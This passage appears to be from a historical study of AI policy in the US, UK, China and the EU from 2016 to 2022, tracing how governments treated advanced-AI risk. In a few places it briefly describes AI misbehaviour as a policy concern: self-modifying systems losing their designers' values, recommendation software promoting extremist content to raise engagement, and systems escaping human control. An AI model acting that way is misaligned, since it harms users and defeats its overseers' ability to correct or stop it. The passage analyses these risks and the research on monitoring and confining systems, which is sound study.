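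The two cases call for different policies on the speed of AI progress, however. The Council wanted more federal money for AI research, partly because it would bring faster progress. It quoted Jason Furman, chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. More funding makes good sense if the fears about superintelligence are unfounded, but if they are justified, faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control superintelligence, and a government might want to put safety research first. Soares had also asked for incentives for developers to cooperate across companies and countries, to discourage a race. A government that saw no danger would have little reason to fund these incentives.

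Bill Hibbard made a different objection in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). Hibbard, whose 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines* had called for democratic control of AI, mocked the Council for repeating a comparison between AI and mobile computing, and thought the appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He argued that because minds have a physical basis, technology will inevitably produce better ones. This is a reason to think that superhuman AI is possible, but not to expect it by any particular date, so it does not refute the Council on timing. He also suspected officials of understating AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, but gave no evidence for this.

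Hibbard's proposals are a stronger challenge. The Council's recommendation on transparency covered software that state and local governments buy with federal grants and use for important decisions about individuals, but Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He accepted that this could help criminals build dangerous systems, so he also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This monitoring would be hard to justify for software that sets bail or recommends films, so the right policy does depend on whether the fears are justified.

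Governments later adopted measures aimed specifically at advanced models. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report to the government any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and the results of its safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

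In the Council's defence, nobody was training anything of that size in 2016, and it was writing only about the near and medium term. But that makes its claim about policy depend on its claim about timing. The Council also overlooked how long some preparations take. If a government needed ten years to pass a law, hire specialists and agree on inspections with other countries, it would have to start by 2020 to be ready by 2030, the earliest date in the Council's footnote.

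### What present harms can teach

The Council argued that fairness and safety are related technical problems, because both involve preventing behaviour that developers did not intend. It gave the example of a photo-captioning program that labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla", although it had been accurate on a high percentage of all photographs in tests. Closer testing of how it labelled faces could have caught the error. Developers will also need to look for rare failures of this kind in more capable systems.

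The workshop on safety and control also recommended learning from people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants. The Council adopted a rule from such fields that developers should not put a system into use unless they can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. The Council did not say who would enforce this rule.

The methods may not carry over to superintelligence. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the most effective protection was then to list many possible bad outcomes and test for each. This works only for outcomes that somebody has thought of, and a highly capable system is dangerous partly because it can find outcomes that nobody has. Andrew Critch of MIRI had written to officials that machine-learning researchers often build something to see what happens, and that nobody should develop superintelligent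 machines that way.

Engineers in older fields learn from accidents. American roads had about one death for every 100 million miles of driving, which gives carmakers many failures to study. Beckstead and Ord told the British government in 2014 that trial and error doesn't work when people might not survive the first error.

Expert staff are easier to move from one problem to the next. The Council recommended that agencies recruit senior technical experts to help write rules for AI products. An official who can question the maker of software that advises judges on bail will also be better at questioning the developer of a general system. The Council's claim about building capacity is therefore partly right. But its approach also included research on longer-term risks, so the claim also depends on whether anybody funded that research.

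### The companion research plan

The White House published NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* alongside the report. One of the plan's strategies concerns the safety and security of AI. The plan lists "goal misspecification", its term for badly specified objectives, among the main difficulties. Unlike Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, it does not tie the danger to consciousness.

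One paragraph is about long-term safety. It begins with the possibility that software might substantially rewrite itself, and asks for research in four areas:

- systems that monitor themselves to check that their behaviour still fits their designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- methods by which a system can infer its users' values and intentions;
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

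This was a good summary of the field's open problems. The last item addresses the danger of a self-improving system losing the values its designers gave it, which the European expert group also described in its draft two years later. The plan also cited specialist work on catastrophic risk from general AI, in the form of a survey of possible responses.

The paragraph did not assign this research to an agency or set a budget for it. The government was then spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research. Elsewhere, the plan called for long-term, sustained research to achieve general AI. A research agency could therefore follow the plan by funding work on more general systems and no work on controlling them.

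Researchers were still asking for work on value alignment six years later. When the White House science office consulted on the plan in March 2022, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, agreed that value alignment was an important open research area (GCRI, 2022). It cited an existing problem in which recommendation software on media sites increases users' engagement by promoting extremist political content.

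### Trump's orders, 2019–2020

President Trump's first executive order on AI, in February 2019, established the American AI Initiative. According to the administration's 2019 update of the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, the initiative was meant to maintain American leadership in AI and reflect the nation's values. The order's first instruction was for federal agencies to prioritise AI research in their annual budgets. The order also led to guidance on regulation from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president.

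In guidance published in November 2020, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies not to hamper innovation needlessly and to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard. The guidance covered only narrow AI. It excluded general AI, which it described as a more theoretical kind that might be conscious, perform at or above human level across many fields, or improve its own abilities. The National Science and Technology Council had given reasons for setting general AI aside in 2016, but the office excluded it by definition, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3. The office's definition also mentioned consciousness, which the Council's had left out.

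The exclusion is understandable in a memo to agencies that regulate cars, medicines and banks, but no other part of the administration's policy on AI regulation covered what the memo left out.

A second order, in December 2020, set nine principles for the government's own use of AI, including accuracy, safety and accountability. One required agencies to monitor their AI regularly and keep the means to override or switch off applications that did not behave as intended. The order did not apply to defence or national security systems, where a failure of control might do the most damage, and it did not regulate what companies built.

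### Rights, standards and chips under Biden, 2022

The Biden administration paid more attention to discrimination and privacy. In October 2022 the White House science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It listed five protections people should have from automated systems: safety and effectiveness, freedom from discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The office stated that the document was not binding or official government policy.

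The *Blueprint* belongs to the ethics frame because it focuses on systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Its call for testing before use could apply to general AI, but the right to a human alternative assumes that people are still in charge of the service.

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary framework that Congress had ordered from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), came closer to addressing advanced AI risk. The 2022 drafts gave organisations a process for identifying, measuring and managing the risks of their AI systems. In the first draft, in March, NIST wrote that if a system posed unacceptable risks, the question was whether to design or deploy it at all. It left organisations, industries and regulators to decide which risks were unacceptable.

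Several groups asked for more. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford non-profit that had begun inside Bostrom's institute, wanted more emphasis on unlikely but very harmful events, "especially catastrophic risks to society", and a new principle on alignment with human values. Chaudhari argued in *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* that Covid-19 had shown that societies suffer when they neglect such events.

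In its second draft, in August, NIST wrote that developers should safely halt both development and deployment, until they had reduced the risks enough, if:

- negative impacts were imminent;
- severe harms were already happening; or
- "catastrophic risks are present".

This is some of the strongest language about extreme risk in any American AI policy document before 2023. It covers development as well as use, so in principle it applies to a dangerous model that a company has trained but not released. GovAI's request may have influenced the language, but NIST received many comments, and the order of events alone cannot show which ones had an effect.

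In September, five researchers asked NIST to keep the sentence. They pointed out in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) that NIST's computer security guidance already had a rating for catastrophic effects on society. NIST kept the sentence, with small changes, in the final version of January 2023.

The same researchers also saw a problem with assessing AI by its intended use. A system like GPT-3 has many uses, so a developer who studies only one can miss both dangers and benefits. They wanted NIST's companion handbook to include the question of what perverse behaviour a system's objective might encourage. Four of them had already written guidance on such questions for the framework's users, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022).

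NIST did not define "catastrophic" where it used the word, so a developer could read it as covering a failed power grid but not a loss of control over an AI system. NIST also left each organisation to judge which of its risks were the highest. To follow this voluntary guidance, a company racing its competitors would have to decide that its most valuable project was too dangerous and stop work on it.

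On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed binding controls on sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded set limits on both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The second limit mattered because training a large model means connecting thousands of chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put it below the limit.

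The department justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, not the danger of losing control of AI. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The controls gave legal force to this competitive aim, but did not limit the size of the models American companies could train.

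Even so, the controls are relevant to advanced AI risk because they showed that a government could regulate the computing power behind the largest models, which by 2022 needed specialised chips made by very few manufacturers.

### Britain's route to a national strategy, 2017–2021

British policy also focused first on industry. In October 2017 Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive, published *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, a review for the government. They made 18 recommendations, mostly on access to data, skills, research and the use of AI by business, and quoted an estimate that AI could add £630 billion to the economy by 2035. The government followed the review in April 2018 with the AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry worth nearly £1 billion.

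The deal created the AI Council, a group of advisers from business, universities and the public sector. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap with 16 recommendations (AI Council, 2021). Its main request was for a national AI strategy, and it cited estimates that AI could raise Britain's output by 10 per cent in 2030. The University of Birmingham (2021) traced the resulting strategy through this roadmap to the 2017 review and called it "reassuringly familiar".

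Most of the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 reads like a continuation of those documents. The UK government organised it around investing in AI, spreading the benefits across the economy and governing the technology, and promised the most "pro-innovation" regulation in the world. But the strategy also discusses general AI, an unfamiliar subject in British industrial policy.

### General AI in the 2021 strategy

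The first passage, "The longer term", begins much as the White House had in 2016, with a history of failed predictions. General AI had seemed about 20 years away since the 1950s. The government's first concern was the systems that already existed, but it also took a "firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology developed, take the possibility of general AI seriously and steer AI in a peaceful direction that fitted human values.

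The American Council had used the same history of failures to argue for leaving the subject largely out of policy. British ministers thought those failures left the possibility open, and that worry about unaligned systems was "by no means restricted to the fringes" of the field. They linked to "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* by Allan Dafoe, who later founded GovAI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook.

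The government warned that AI could disrupt the world long before any system "wakes up". The phrase was probably a joke about science fiction, but it weakens the passage by again suggesting that consciousness is what would make general AI dangerous.

In the second passage, near the end in the chapter on governance, the government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI and "the unforeseeable changes that it would mean" for Britain and the world. It promised a more precise way of monitoring AI progress. It also said central government would work with the security services to consider both narrow and more general AI as a "top-level security issue".

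These intentions became the last two of the chapter's ten actions. The wording at the end of the chapter differs from the summary at the front of the strategy.

| Action | End of the chapter | Summary at the front |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Long-term safety | Coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks, including a review of its technical expertise | Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning to make government more aware of AI safety, within six months |
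| 10. Catastrophic risks | Work with national security, defence and leading researchers to learn how to anticipate and prevent them | Work with the same groups to learn what the public sector can do to "safely advance AI" and mitigate them, in a year or more |

Preventing a catastrophe is a more ambitious aim than mitigating one, and the summary adds the progress of AI to the same sentence. But in both versions of action 10, the government promised only to improve its understanding, which it could do by holding meetings. Action 9 was easier to check, because people could see whether the government had an assessment process or a horizon-scanning team.

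The two passages fill about two pages of a strategy more than 60 pages long. Only two of the 39 actions in the summary are about long-term safety or catastrophic risk, and the government committed no money to either. Someone reading the strategy for its plans on visas, start-ups or health data could easily have missed them.

### Who pressed for the British passages

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is a more likely influence on the government's decision to add general AI than the AI Council, whose priorities were industrial. In June 2021 the think tank published *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther. Ord had asked the government in 2014 to include AI in its horizon scanning. Mercer had been a policy adviser to a minister, and Dannreuther had been a consultant in the Cabinet Office.

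Supporters of the centre credited it with the section on general AI, and the timing is consistent with that, since the strategy appeared three months later. But the supporters had an interest in claiming a success, and the government did not explain where the passages came from. The centre had also joined a campaign that was already several years old, so the drafters had plenty of similar advice to draw on. In 2016 Huw Price had asked MPs for a permanent body to monitor long-term AI, and in 2017 the research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had given evidence to the Lords.

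Ord welcomed the strategy in a joint statement with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge centre. They praised the commitments on horizon scanning, monitoring progress and safety research, and offered their help. The strategy's main weakness was that these commitments were not yet funded, and Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the government must now pay for them in its upcoming spending review.

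### The regulation paper of July 2022

The government's next major statement was a July 2022 policy paper, *Establishing a Pro-Innovation Approach to Regulating AI*. It proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines, broadcasting and data protection, apply six principles in their own fields. The principles covered safety, security, transparency, fairness, legal responsibility and ways to challenge a decision. The paper proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law.

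The government asked these regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns for which there was evidence, and not on hypothetical or minor ones. This is good advice for a medicines regulator choosing between a diagnostic tool that misses tumours and a robot doctor that does not exist. But the paper did not explain how regulators should treat a risk that was both potentially very high and, so far, hypothetical, such as the risk from general AI that ministers had said they took seriously ten months earlier.

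It was also unclear which regulator would be responsible. The government wanted to regulate the use of AI in particular settings rather than the technology itself, so a hospital's chatbot and a bank's chatbot would have different regulators even if both relied on the same model. The company that trained the model might not be answerable to either regulator for how capable or controllable the model was. It could also train a much more powerful model before anyone had put that model to a use that a regulator covered.

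## China's plans, ethics codes and algorithm rules, 2017–2022

China had binding rules on the algorithms that choose what people see online by March 2022, four months before British ministers proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. Chinese officials had also promised since 2017 to make AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". Some Western specialists take this phrase to mean mainly that the Communist Party should control what AI systems tell people. Others see a growing concern about people losing control of the systems themselves. The phrase is hard to interpret partly because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

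### The State Council's plan of July 2017

In an earlier industrial plan, from May 2016, officials promised support for smart homes, self-driving cars, drones and wearable devices, but did not discuss the risks of more capable AI (*"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated in 2022 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University).

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the much broader *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. As a strategy rather than a law, it sets tasks for ministries, local governments and companies but no penalties for failing to complete them. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) thought that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, had driven the plan partly to stay relevant. The State Council put that ministry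 in charge of carrying out the plan.

Rogier Creemers, a China specialist at Leiden, called the plan a "Santa's list" of aims, with little about how to achieve them beyond spending money. He also wrote that officials had used real political capital to draft it and would put considerable resources behind it. He thought they had included some phrases only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. It would therefore be unwise to read much into any single phrase.

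DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the standard English version, gives these targets:

| Deadline | China's position in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and an ability to assess and control AI security |
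| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

The core industry would have to grow by about 21 per cent a year throughout the 2020s to meet these targets. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) puts a trillion yuan at about $150 billion.

The industry ministry soon added more detailed targets for products. One was for speech recognition in Chinese to reach an average accuracy of 96 per cent by 2020, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the ministry's action plan. The State Council's target for assessing and controlling AI included no number.

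Most of the plan is about competitiveness. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition", and American officials later treated the plan as a challenge. But the plan also listed dangers, including job losses, violations of privacy, and problems for law, social stability and international relations. The State Council had these risks in mind when it promised safe, reliable and controllable development. The plan also treated AI as a means of controlling people, since the State Council wanted to use it to detect changes in "group cognition" and psychology early enough to maintain social stability.

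### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. In English-language debates about AI, safety usually means that a system does not cause harm through its own faults, while security usually means that it can withstand attackers or that the state is protected. A translator has to use both words or judge from the context which one the writer meant.

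In August 2017 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, posted his own translation of the plan's section on supervising AI in a comment on fortyeridania's (2017) post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* on the online forum LessWrong. He complained that the translators of the published version had written "security" throughout the section without considering the context.

| Published version | Wei Dai's version |
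|---|---|
| "AI security supervision and evaluation system" | "AI safety supervision and evaluation system" |
| "early warning mechanism of AI security monitoring" | "AI safety monitoring and early warning mechanism" |
| "security protection system" | "safety and security protection system" |
| "secure and controllable" | "safe and controllable" |
| "AI security certification" | "AI safety certification" |
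| "national security and secrecy protection" | The same |

In the published translation, the State Council seems to want to protect the country and its networks from enemies, while in Wei Dai's it seems to want something closer to the testing and certification of aircraft. His choice suits much of the section better, because the State Council also asked for ways to test AI systems for uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand a system's decisions). The published translation itself uses "safety supervision" a few paragraphs earlier.

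The new translation changes less than it might seem to. In both versions, national security and secrecy come first, and cybersecurity is also included. Both focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Neither mentions a system that people cannot stop.

The State Council may have come closer to that idea when it asked for international study of "robot alienation", a phrase it did not define. Wei Dai explained that the Chinese word for alienation combines characters meaning "different" and "transform", and usually refers to Karl Marx's theory of alienation. He found few other uses of the phrase online and guessed that it meant robots developing alien or unaligned values. Another commenter relayed a friend's suggestion that it meant the alienation of workers who lose their jobs to robots. The phrase appears beside "safety supervision", which slightly favours Wei Dai's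 guess.

"Controllable" is also ambiguous, since it can mean free of dependence on foreign suppliers or subject to human control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, used it in the first sense in a white paper on AI security. It called for "secure and controllable" development of chips, sensors and basic algorithms to end what it described as a "stranglehold" on these basic technologies, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of excerpts.

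### The ethics codes

In October 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, to guard against AI's potential risks. CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes him as asking for the "security, reliability, and controllability" of AI to safeguard people's interests and national security. Several codes of ethics appeared in 2019.

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* addressed advanced AI more explicitly than China's other ethics codes of the period. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released them on 25 May 2019, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. The last of the 15 principles encourages continuous research on the potential risks of general AI and superintelligence, and "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. Another calls for cooperation to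 avoid a "malicious AI race". In April 2019, the European Commission's expert group had moved general AI and superintelligence into a footnote that recorded many members' doubts.

The Beijing principles also use both English words for *anquan*, calling for security for data, safety for the surroundings where people use a system, and both for the system itself. The drafters clearly understood the distinction, and they saw controlling risks as more than protecting the state.

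These principles were not government policy, but the science ministry and Beijing's city government backed the academy that released them, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists the other sponsors as Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

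On 17 June, an expert committee that the science ministry had set up in March published eight national governance principles. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the text lists seven members, including Yi Zeng and people from JD.com and Megvii. The translators wrote "secure/safe and controllable" to show the ambiguity in the Chinese. The committee asked for continued research on risks from "increasingly advanced AI", to ensure that AI "always moves in a direction that is beneficial to society". This closely resembles the final Beijing principle but does not mention general AI or superintelligence. The committee probably adapted the earlier wording, since Zeng contributed to both texts, but it published no reason for omitting those terms.

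Meanwhile, an industry alliance with more than 250 members had drafted a pledge of self-discipline. The alliance was at least semi-official, since institutions led by CAICT had founded it. According to New America's *Translation* (2019) of the draft, signatories would ensure that people could supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of "loss of system control". They would also prevent AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position". It was unclear whether all the members would sign.

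In August, a set of guidelines with no named authors appeared at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The translation, WAIC (2019), warns that as algorithms learn by themselves and become harder to explain, people may suffer a "loss of control over technology". It proposes testing important systems, designing systems that people can understand and continually calibrating them to human values. This is a brief but recognisable account of the alignment problem. Most of the guidelines are about data, copyright, jobs and legal liability.

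On 25 September 2021, the science ministry's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee wrote in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that people must have the right to refuse AI services and to end a system's operation at any time, and that AI must be "always under human control". The norms apply to research as well as products, so they could cover a dangerous system before anyone sells it. But the committee did not specify how the norms would be enforced or violations punished, and a right to switch off a system does not give anyone the technical means to do so. According to the official announcement, the drafters mainly considered public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness.

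At least one member of the committee, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, was studying general AI directly. He co-wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), which warned of significant risks to humanity from models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine's "autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control. Several American and British writers also treated consciousness as part of the danger. Also in 2021, CAICT and a research arm of JD.com recommended caution in research on general AI.

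### The rules on recommendation algorithms

Regulators also wrote binding rules, which had different origins. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) begins with Toutiao, a popular news app whose algorithms chose stories for each reader, weakening the party's control over which news people saw. In 2020 a widely read magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms put riders in danger, and regulators responded to the public anger by adding protections for workers.

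Four agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), signed the recommendation rules on 31 December 2021. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover much of what AI did for ordinary internet users at the time, although the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in them.

Suppose a company launches a video app in China and an algorithm picks each viewer's next clip. Under DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of the rules, the process works like this:

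1. The app falls within the rules because it uses an algorithm to provide information to users in mainland China. A search engine or a platform that assigns deliveries would too.
2. The company has to check its algorithms and data regularly, stop the spread of unlawful material and report it to the authorities. It must fill prominent places, such as the front page and lists of popular searches, with material that fits "mainstream value orientations".
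3. It has to explain the basic workings of its recommendations to users. They can switch the recommendations off or delete the tags that the company uses to profile them.
4. If the app could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must file details with the regulator within ten working days of starting the service. These include the type of algorithm and the company's own assessment of it. The company also needs a security assessment.
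5. The regulator has 30 working days to check that the filing is complete and issue a number, which the company displays in the app.
6. If the company fails to file or breaks certain other duties, the regulator can issue a warning and order it to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend updates and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500 to $15,000.

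The fine is small for a large company, but a suspension could be expensive. Other provisions ban algorithmic fake news, unreasonable price differences based on customers' habits, and algorithms that lead users into addiction. Delivery platforms must protect workers' pay and rest. However, regulators dropped the draft's explicit ban on discriminatory user tags from the final version.

### The deep synthesis rules

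"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulators' term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. According to Sheehan, technology companies promoted it as a less alarming term than "deepfakes". Three agencies signed the rules on deep synthesis on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules appeared on the regulator's website on 11 December, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), and took effect on 10 January 2023.

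The definition includes question-and-answer dialogue, so it covers chatbots. Under the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), several groups have duties:

- Service providers must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, review both what users type and what the system produces, and report illegal content.
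- Technical supporters, the organisations that supply the underlying technology, must keep training data secure and review their algorithms regularly.
- App stores must check a service's filing and security assessment.
- Users must not make or spread fake news with the technology.

Providers must put an unobtrusive mark on everything their systems generate. They must add a conspicuous label to content that could mislead people, such as face swaps or chatbot text that reads like a person's writing. Nobody may remove the mark or the label.

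The filing rules are much like those for recommendation algorithms, but they also cover technical supporters. A supplier needs a security assessment if its tools edit faces or voices, or generate other content that might involve national security or "the nation's image". This gave Chinese regulators a way to regulate the developer of a model as well as the company that used it. The British proposals of July 2022 had no clear way to do this.

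The rules still focused on whether a service could sway the public, imitate a real person or embarrass the state, and did not measure how capable or controllable a model was. The filing system would not cover a model that was very good at breaking into computer networks if the company that trained it provided no internet service with it. In a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan concluded that information control was a central goal of both sets of rules and of the 2023 draft rules on generative AI. He also stressed the protections for workers and consumers.

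### What "controllable" meant

Alex Colville argues for the political reading in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He describes a standard for testing AI models that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. It requires at least 2,000 test questions and lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. In sample questions written to accompany it, efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as a threat to national unity.

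Colville also reports the opposing view. Sheehan argues that official uses of "AI safety" have started to include international concerns, especially about existential risk. Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, sees a surprising consensus between leading Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. His evidence is a pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

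Most of this evidence is too recent to show what officials meant in 2017 or 2021. Sheehan thinks the official meaning had only started to widen by the mid-2020s. If so, it was presumably narrower in 2017 and 2021. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, lists unemployment and changes to social ethics among the long-term challenges that worried the leadership. These match the priorities in the 2017 plan.

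But people close to the government were discussing AI safety as well as censorship. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI policy at Oxford, rejected the claim that China had little or no discussion of AI safety and ethics. He pointed to a book by the research institute of the internet company Tencent, which had chapters calling for more awareness of AI safety. He found no consensus in China about where AI development would end. The Tencent book is stronger evidence of a debate among experts than of a government position.

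CAICT's paper on AI security supports both readings. Its researchers evidently saw no conflict between protecting the party's rule and keeping AI under control. The paper lists threats to the "political system" among AI's risks, and censorship and the monitoring of public opinion among its useful applications. It also cites the Asilomar principles, a 2017 list that many AI researchers had signed and that includes the risks of superintelligence. It calls for AI to be more consistent with human values and for countries to avoid an AI arms race.

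The meaning therefore depended largely on which government body was writing. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, wrote mostly about content. Its deep synthesis rules use "safe and controllable" to describe the technical safeguards that providers need, in an article on information security that also covers user registration and fraud. The science ministry's committee wrote about people's right to stop a machine, which seems to have little to do with censorship.

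Only the regulators' algorithm rules had legal force. If a company refused to file a popular recommendation algorithm, the regulator could fine it and temporarily suspend its information updates. A company that built a system nobody could switch off but kept it in the laboratory would have broken only the ethical norms, which carried no penalty.

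## Drafting the EU AI Act, 2020–2022

The European Union spent these years drafting the AI Act, a law much broader than China's algorithm rules, but none of it was in force by the end of 2022. Several drafts are public, whereas national strategies are usually published only as finished texts. The drafts show additions in bold and deletions struck through, so readers can see which wording remained after negotiations among 27 governments, though not always who wanted a change or why.

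### From the White Paper to the Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) began with the benefits of AI, such as better medical diagnoses and more efficient farming. The first risks it named, quoted in AI Standards Hub's *White paper on artificial intelligence*, were opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal use. The Commission proposed to focus new rules on high-risk AI, identified by both its sector and its intended use. Software that books hospital appointments would not count as high-risk, because its use is not risky even though health care is a risky sector.

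The Commission proposed the Act itself on 21 April 2021. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* also started with benefits, including "key competitive advantages" for European companies. The proposal had three main sets of rules:

- Banned practices, such as manipulating people subliminally in ways that harm them, social scoring by public authorities, and most live facial recognition by police in public places.
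- High-risk uses, which included safety components of certain products and a list of uses in eight areas, among them education, employment, policing and border control. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, had to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and check that the system met the requirements before selling it.
- Transparency duties for systems that talk to people, read their emotions or generate realistic fake content.

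Most other AI faced no new duties. The high-risk requirements turned much of the expert group's 2019 guidelines into law, but they applied only to systems whose intended purpose was listed. A system's intended purpose was the use its provider described in the instructions and marketing. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, criticised the proposal for relying so heavily on intended purpose.

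### A language model in a hiring tool

Suppose one company sells access to a language model without saying what it is for, and a small firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the Commission's proposal:

1. The developer has described no high-risk use, so its model is not a high-risk system and the high-risk requirements do not apply to it.
2. The small firm sells its tool for recruitment, which is on the list. It becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties.
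3. The firm tests the tool and finds that it marks down applicants with Muslim names. The cause is in the model's training data, which the firm has never seen and cannot change.
4. The firm asks the developer for help, but the developer has no duty under the Act to give it. The firm can filter the results, find another model or abandon the product.
5. Other firms build tutoring, advertising and translation software on the same model. Some of them inherit the same fault, and those whose uses are not on the list don't have to look for it.

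The scheme works reasonably well for single-purpose software, because the company that decides the software's purpose usually also built it. With a general-purpose model, one company builds the system and another decides what to use it for. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take on General Purpose AI* called the result a major loophole for some of the world's largest technology companies.

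### The Slovenian and French drafts

The Future of Life Institute, one of the four groups that had asked MPs for a commission on AI in 2016, raised the problem early in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (August 2021). According to a reader's summary (*FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*), the institute wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuse. It also wanted the law to cover harms that are small for each person but large for society, such as the effect of targeted political advertising on an election.

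In comments that the Council of the EU (2021) collected in October, Belgium asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier was responsible for reducing a risk. It worried that suppliers would use contracts to pass all the responsibility to users.

The Council consists of ministers from the member states, and the country holding its six-month rotating presidency drafts the compromises. Slovenia circulated the first on 29 November 2021, after 18 governments had sent written comments. This text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a on general-purpose systems. Such systems would have no intended purpose in the legal sense, so selling or using one would not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. Anyone who put one to a regulated use would become its provider under the Act.

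For the language model and the hiring tool, this mostly spelled out what already followed from the Commission's scheme. But it also ruled out a different reading, which the Future of Life Institute set out in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The institute argued that a system that can recognise both skin cancer and potholes has two intended purposes, and that a general-purpose system can have many more. In its view, the developer should answer for all of them, including the dangerous ones. The institute credited Axel Voss with suggesting a version of its definition in the European Parliament. Voss was the German member who had proposed cutting the reference to a threat to human survival from the robotics resolution in 2016.

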